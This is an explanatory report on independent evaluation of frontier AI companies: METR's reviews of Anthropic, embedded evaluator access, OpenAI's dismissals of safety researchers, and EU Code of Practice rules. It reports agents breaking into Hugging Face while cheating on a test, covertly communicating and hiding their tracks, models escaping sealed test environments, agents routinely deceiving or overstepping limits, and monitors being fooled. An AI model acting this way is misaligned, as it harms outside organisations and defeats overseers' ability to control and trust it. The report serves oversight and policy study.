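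If Anthropic agreed with her, its models would count as highly capable, and a heavily redacted report on them would need an outside review. If it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, the policy would commit it to delaying development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But only Anthropic's own conclusions trigger these requirements, so a reviewer's opinion is not enough. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

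### What a review can do after the release

METR has published all of these reviews after the models' public release, except the review of Model 2, which customers could not use when the report's coverage ended.

| Model and subject | Release | METR's review | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, sabotage | 22 May 2025 | 28 October 2025 | about 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1, sabotage | 5 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 12 weeks |
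| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | 5 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | 5 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, misalignment | early June 2026 | 20 October 2026 | over 4 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, automated research | early June 2026 | 5 November 2026 | about 5 months |

By the time the last two reviews came out, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5.

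The delay is partly built into the policy. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, regardless of what it launches in between. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the rule on outside review does not apply to these analyses. Even when the review of a risk report is on time, it starts after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, and that it may require this later.

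Late reviews can still help. A company can restrict or withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so a bad finding could limit further harm. It could also change how staff use the models inside the company, even long after public release. But a late review cannot undo a sabotaged experiment or the theft of a model's weights.

A review can also cover later models in advance. Anthropic's pilot report covered future models within a stated scope as well as Opus 4, and METR agreed that the risk would be low for those too. If Anthropic released another model of similar ability, the outside review would already exist. Models beyond that scope have the greatest need for review, but they have none at launch.

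One remedy would be to require a finished outside review before the release of any model not covered by a report that an outsider has already reviewed. Minor updates would go ahead as they do now. Major releases would face a substantial delay, since the pilot review took METR ten weeks. Anthropic has shown that it can hold a model back for longer than that. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply quoted by thezvi that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available only in June, after it had strengthened their safeguards against hacking.

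### Checking an argument or building one

A reviewer starts from the developer's list of dangers and the developer's evidence, and errors in an argument are easier to spot than omissions. METR did find omissions. In the pilot, it pointed out that a model could harm safety research by steering it in unhelpful directions, while Anthropic had focused on the model carrying out experiments badly. But METR marked "agree" for all nine pathways in its summary, and readers cannot tell whether it would have drawn up the same nine itself.

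METR also wrote its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This pilot study examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run without authorisation, which METR calls "rogue deployment". METR chose the question and studied it across four companies, whereas a review of one developer's report covers only that developer. METR still needed the companies' cooperation.

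Reviewing the developer's argument has an advantage over independent assessment because the developer has to commit to claims. Once Anthropic had claimed in writing that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, anyone could ask whether that was still true of the next model. By contrast, a company can read an outsider's assessment and say nothing. Reviewing is also much less work, as the October 2026 review shows, so a small organisation can do more of it.

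The best arrangement is probably for an outside reviewer to examine both the company's internal data and its argument, as METR did with Anthropic in November. METR could then give its own view on whether the models had crossed a threshold, as well as on how well Anthropic had reasoned.

With less access, METR had to rely on Anthropic's good faith, and in the pilot it disclosed where it had done so. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing effort behind each model, and those estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was no dramatic leap. METR got permission to test the answers to its checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and allowed METR to contact other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account did not differ substantially from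 the company's.

Even honest answers would not have been enough. Anthropic gave its first answer about the chain of thought before it had looked closely, and it corrected itself only because METR asked for details. A reviewer who depends on the company's answers has to know which ones to question. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave the six researchers access close to that of employees and waived its right to block what they publish. With that access, they can now look for some of the answers themselves.

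## Evaluators with standing access inside companies

The arrangements described so far mostly take effect just before a model reaches customers or afterward. METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that this is the wrong time to check. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices, where the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before it leaves the company that trained it.

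Somebody could steal the model's weights. Employees could secretly use the model for their own ends. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. Testing before release does little to prevent theft, and if staff have already been using the model for months, testing comes too late to prevent misuse or sabotage during that time.

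Training is harder to undo than a release. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its staff from using it, but thieves can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore asked developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before using it widely inside the company, and strengthen protections for employees who report problems. It still supported tests before release, which can keep criminals from getting help with cyberattacks or weapons, but thought developers were neglecting the other measures.

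An evaluator needs internal records, conversations with staff and repeated visits to learn how a company uses its own models, and two weeks of access to one model isn't enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also communicated with each other without authorisation that summer and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI has since been reviewing what its agents did and notifying other organisations whose systems they affected.

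A rule about releases would not have prevented this, because the harm happened during a test, which is supposed to come before the release decision. Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. It disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had entered outside organisations' systems. By early October METR was investigating those cases too.

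OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its records of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' actions and received a more complete set only on the last visit. If they had kept to two days, they would have based their findings on the incomplete set.

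OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. METR had reported no change of tone in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol about a month before the break-in. Both groups acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report.

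### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had begun examining companies' internal use of AI before the break-in. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.

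METR assessed the companies rather than single models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a model was being released. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR considers this a much more promising way to study misaligned AI than the usual assessment of one model at its release. The approach suits this danger because an agent's chance of doing damage inside a company depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

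That danger was unauthorised "rogue deployment", and METR sorted its evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the models' means, METR ran them on benchmarks and on eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

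METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face agents fit this pattern fairly well, since they were trying to do well on a test.

Monitoring systems have caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varies. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes, as they do to a model's chain of thought.

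This reassurance depends on models having to write out long chains of reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' most capable models all had to, partly because the companies had told it how those models were built. Someone testing the models through an interface could only have guessed at this.

METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

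### The terms of the pilot

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But this did not apply to every kind of work. In June, OpenAI's staff still had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

After METR wrote each company a private report, the company also controlled which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

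Any company could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, up to the point where it approved the use of its information. This "silent exit" could make the companies in a report look safer than the industry is. Suppose that one company in five has a problem that would alarm the public, and that three in four of those companies would leave to avoid exposure. The share of companies with such a problem among those still in the report would be

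$\dfrac{0.20\times 0.25}{1-0.20\times 0.75}=\dfrac{0.05}{0.85}\approx 6\%$

so a reader would see a problem in about 6% of companies when the true figure was 20%. The numbers are invented. Four of the biggest developers did stay to the end, which suggests that the option did little harm this time, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR disclosed all this itself, along with some effects that no contract required. It depends on good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a customer or legislator might want. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

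METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The only other exercise METR lists ran from August to October 2026, which matches the dates of its study of research speed at Anthropic. That study covered one company and one question.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Dario Amodei had proposed such embedded evaluators in a September essay. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the information on the public's behalf and publish reasoned conclusions with the evidence they could share.

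CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Evaluator publishes without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None |
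| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to UA.News, Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

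Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can redact information only in narrowly defined categories, which include the three that are off limits. METR may describe what Anthropic removed and dispute the reasons, without revealing the information. METR published another review five days later, under terms it had agreed to earlier that let Anthropic veto publication. The newer terms are much better for the public.

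Excluding architecture could matter a good deal. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR relied on information about architecture to conclude that models had to reason in readable words. A future design might let a model do more reasoning without writing it down, and evaluators would need to know about that change early. Anthropic could still answer a specific question about it, but METR would again have to trust the company's answer. But architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and METR also works with Anthropic's competitors.

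The first tier resembles the older contracts. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it wanted to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work and the two sides got to know each other. That is understandable, but Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. An evaluator hoping for better terms has a reason to be lenient, as the Stanford researchers warned about early testers.

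Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The terms changed quickly in the days before the announcement. On 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions.

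The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having a company's employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Constant supervision would make it hard for staff to speak frankly. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews.

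METR has its own precautions. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), new employees practise responding to sensitive questions in mock interrogations, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. The companies' concern is still reasonable, because in August METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

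### OpenAI's promise and the three dismissals

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Days later, the company agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". OpenAI has since told Reuters that it does not seek to approve the full text of their reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

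OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before making the promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

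The two researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

On 22 October, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more openness in future. This visit and the Hugging Face investigation, both by outside evaluators, were temporary. OpenAI is not known to have given anyone standing access comparable to METR's at Anthropic.

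Early in October, between the promise and the summary, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

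Korbak believed the real reason for his dismissal was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, not his contact with METR. Balesni also called the official grounds a pretext. In a letter posted on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

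OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It later referred to a "significant breach of trust". It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was still committed to outside evaluators.

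The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged misconduct, possibly because it can't do so without disclosing what it wants to protect, and the researchers can't easily rebut an unspecified accusation. But even if OpenAI is right, the episode is a problem for embedded evaluation. Evaluators learned of gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts by asking questions, and they need employees who feel safe answering. An employee assigned to deal with outsiders should have written rules about what to share, and a written reason if the company decides the employee broke them. Whistleblower laws may help some employees, but most conversations with an evaluator are routine work, which those laws might not cover.

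### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR published the results of its study at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Its researchers had worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and reviewing data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects how much time anyone has to prepare for more dangerous models.

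METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

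METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this means it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

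In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees who used the newest model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, since employees had answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR had faulted the same kind of evidence in its May review of Anthropic's risk report. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if further automation speeds up research more.

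This study is the best evidence so far for METR's argument of January 2025. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Three of these, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As thezvi pointed out, one could argue from the released models alone that there had been a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

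The dispute is about Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, as it could in METR's review of the risk report, published the same day. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

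Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that information about what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

The safety argument has some force, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a company with valuable secrets has an incentive to conclude that they are also dangerous. Readers can't tell whether safety or commercial interest explains a given redaction. The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its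 view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so other experts can't check it for mistakes.

Even METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A second group of experts with the same access would help, and so would giving an oversight body the full report, as Kalkar and colleagues proposed.

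McCandlish wrote that this study began well before the embedded access and is separate from it. If Anthropic keeps to the narrower categories it announced in October, a later report on the same question should contain more of the evidence. But it may not, because the October announcement also listed computing power and training among the topics the company cannot discuss publicly, and these probably make up much of what it removed in November.

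Despite the redactions, the study had an effect that an ordinary pre-release test could hardly have had. On 12 September, Amodei had called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and METR then reported that his own company's pace of improvement had doubled. Bovens would count such publicity as a possible consequence, but METR had no power to make Anthropic slow down.

### Who pays, and whether closeness helps

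METR takes no fees and relies on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need developers' fees to survive. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Replacing that free use would cost money, and METR's best-known work also depends on access to unreleased models and internal records, which donations cannot buy.

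Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, is more awkward. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September and will pay it directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, like its rules for reviewers of risk reports, exclude shareholders and organisations that depend on the company. A firm as big as Accenture may well pass that test and still have a valuable partnership to protect. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators proposed the stricter standard that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. They also asked for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

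Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This removes the fee but favours organisations that already have rich donors, and it leaves Anthropic to choose among them. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, is in early talks.

Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so. METR's disclosures support her claim. While working under temporary arrangements, it left some unflattering claims out of the *Frontier Risk Report* and considered developers' future willingness to work with it when drafting the Hugging Face report. Six people who share an office with the staff they assess will probably feel more pressure, and they will have more to lose if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

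But METR could not have made its most useful findings from a distance. Its researchers found weaknesses in two companies' monitoring by working inside those companies, and they learned how fast Anthropic was progressing from its unreleased models. Outsiders would see little, though they could write about it more bluntly because they would have no relationship with the company to protect.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have rotating teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and he argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping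 up with the documents and leave much of the company unexamined. John Strand, owner of another security firm, welcomed the access and hoped other developers would copy it. Both prefer six evaluators to none, and Krell proposes adding more as models become more capable.

Rotating examiners would help with closeness to company employees as well as workload, since an examiner who will move on next year has less reason to protect a friendship. METR could do this without anyone's permission if it had enough staff, though the ban on working at two developers at once would make it harder.

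A bank examiner also works for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. METR has been careful not to claim that kind of authority. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its position at Anthropic is stronger now, because it can see more and publish without approval. But the terms reported in October don't require Anthropic to wait for METR to finish an assessment before releasing a model, or to respond to an assessment.

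## European law: outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

The arrangements so far have rested on developers' agreement or, in June 2026, on American export controls. The European Union has a law written for AI models, the AI Act, which puts duties on "providers", its term for developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for neglecting those duties.

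### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 further requires providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

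The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

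Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation without expressly requiring external evaluators. The detailed rule on external evaluators is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can choose to sign.

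### Who signed the Code

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission has promised to focus on whether they do so. Other providers have the same legal duties but must prove compliance in another way.

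Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Code of Practice. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names in September 2026, down from 28 in April, but no leading developer had left the list. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

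Meta refused to sign the Code. It complained that the Code would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Because the detailed rule on outside evaluators is in the Code, Meta has more room than its competitors to argue that its internal tests are enough.

### From the framework to the model report

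The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* begins with the provider's safety framework. The provider must consider four dangers and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached.

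Before launch, the provider evaluates the model, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the results with its risk tiers. It must leave a safety margin, for example in case the tests did not reveal everything the model can do. The provider may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

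The provider then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must contain a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The provider must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. OpenAI promised in 2025 to give the public this kind of explanation, and under the Code a regulator can demand it.

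| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of approval |
| Outside evaluation | At least 20 business days, for most risks and methods |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By launch |
| Update the report on the provider's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
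| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement |

The provider can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must send an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for proceeding. It may redact the full report only where national security law requires it. The public gets only a summary, and only as far as managing the risks requires one.

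The AI Office may first read the provider's reasons on the day customers get the model. The Code gives it no period to review them, and the provider does not need its approval to launch. The Danish committee that Bovens describes, by contrast, questioned ministers before they went to Brussels. The AI Office can act against a hosted model after launch, but that would do little good if the provider had let people download the weights.

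### The rule on outside evaluators and its exceptions

In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter excuses it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2. It also excuses signatories that fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators they identified.

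A provider whose search fails must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. In either case, it must justify the exception in its Model Report.

To use the exception for similar safety, the provider compares its new model with a "safe reference model". The new model must not create a materially different route to harm. It must score no higher on simple benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The exception sensibly spares outside evaluators from retesting a smaller version of a model they have already examined.

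However, the definition does not require outsiders to have tested the reference model. It can be a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025, when the Code did not yet exist. It can also be a later model that went through the full assessment without an outside evaluator because its provider did not find one.

The exception could also let small increases add up without any outside test. Suppose each new model scores 3% higher than the last, and the provider calls the increase minor and uses the previous model as its reference. After ten releases, the score would be about 34% higher (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). The provider would have to claim each time that the risk had not materially increased, and the AI Office could challenge that claim. It would be simpler to require that outsiders have tested the reference model, since the provider would then have to compare every release with the last model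 an outsider examined.

The exception for a failed search reflects a shortage of evaluators, but it gives a reluctant provider an incentive to offer poor terms. An evaluator who needs confidential information counts as qualified only after agreeing to protect it, so a provider could perhaps reject anyone who objected to its confidentiality agreement. In the invented example at the start, losing the independent evaluator raises the chance of releasing a faulty model from 10.7% to 24%, even with a binding rule in place. The AI Office should ask to see the terms a provider offered as well as the advertisement.

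### Independence and publication

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. METR meets the financial condition more easily than Accenture, Anthropic's paid evaluator, but the definition does not specify how much money amounts to dependence. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

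The Code gives evaluators' right to publish stronger protection after a model's launch than before it. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for what they publish, and normally cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts include terms that let the company refuse publication of results from versions it withholds, and such terms would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

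The Code has no such limit for tests before launch. The provider must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. An evaluator that finds a serious fault before launch may therefore have to rely on the AI Office to act on it.

### What counts as appropriate access

Outside evaluators are entitled to "adequate" access, information and time. For many details the standard is what is "appropriate", which under the Code's glossary can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best, so what the law expects of the industry depends partly on the industry's own practices. According to the Code's introduction, however, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art.

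*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, proposes a more precise way to describe access, based on three dimensions: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The information developers provide includes details of the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, the developer's own tests, and its safeguards.

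The paper combines these dimensions into three access levels, which describe what is available to the evaluator. The assurance levels proposed for audits instead grade how much confidence a result justifies.

| Access level | What the evaluator gets | An example of what it can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Answers to prompts, chains of thought, versions without safeguards, basic information, at least 20 business days | The model can help with a particular attack, because it did so in a test | That no unusual prompt triggers a hidden behaviour |
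| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also the probabilities behind the model's words, further training on the evaluator's data, and more detail on internal tests | How likely the model is to give a specific harmful answer, even a rare one | Whether the model's internal workings show it is holding back |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Also the model's full internal workings, complete internal test reports, and more than 20 business days | Whether those workings contain signs that the model is underperforming on purpose | That the model will behave safely in every real use |

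The difference between AL1 and AL2 is easiest to see with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only repeat the prompt needs *n* attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, where

$1-(1-0.0001)^n=0.95$

which gives about 30,000 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probability of each successive word can multiply them and get the chance of that exact answer almost at once. This works only for answers the evaluator has thought of, and a slightly different wording has its own probability.

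The paper considers AL1 the minimum under the Code and suggests it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 would suit a model with a significant jump in ability, and the paper considers this level clearly within developers' reach. AL3 would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation. By January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried the deepest kind of access on a closed model, so its advantages for closed models are still partly a guess based on work with models that anyone can download.

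Actual tests have fallen short even of AL1. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after enforcement had begun and although Anthropic had signed the Code. The Code gives 20 days only as an example of an appropriate period, and Anthropic may have given another evaluator longer, so this does not prove a breach. The AI Office could still ask about the discrepancy, since the Model Report has to describe the access each outside evaluator received.

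### What the AI Office can do and what it has done

Providers' duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left this enforcement date unchanged.

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to correct a problem. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined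 up to €600 million.

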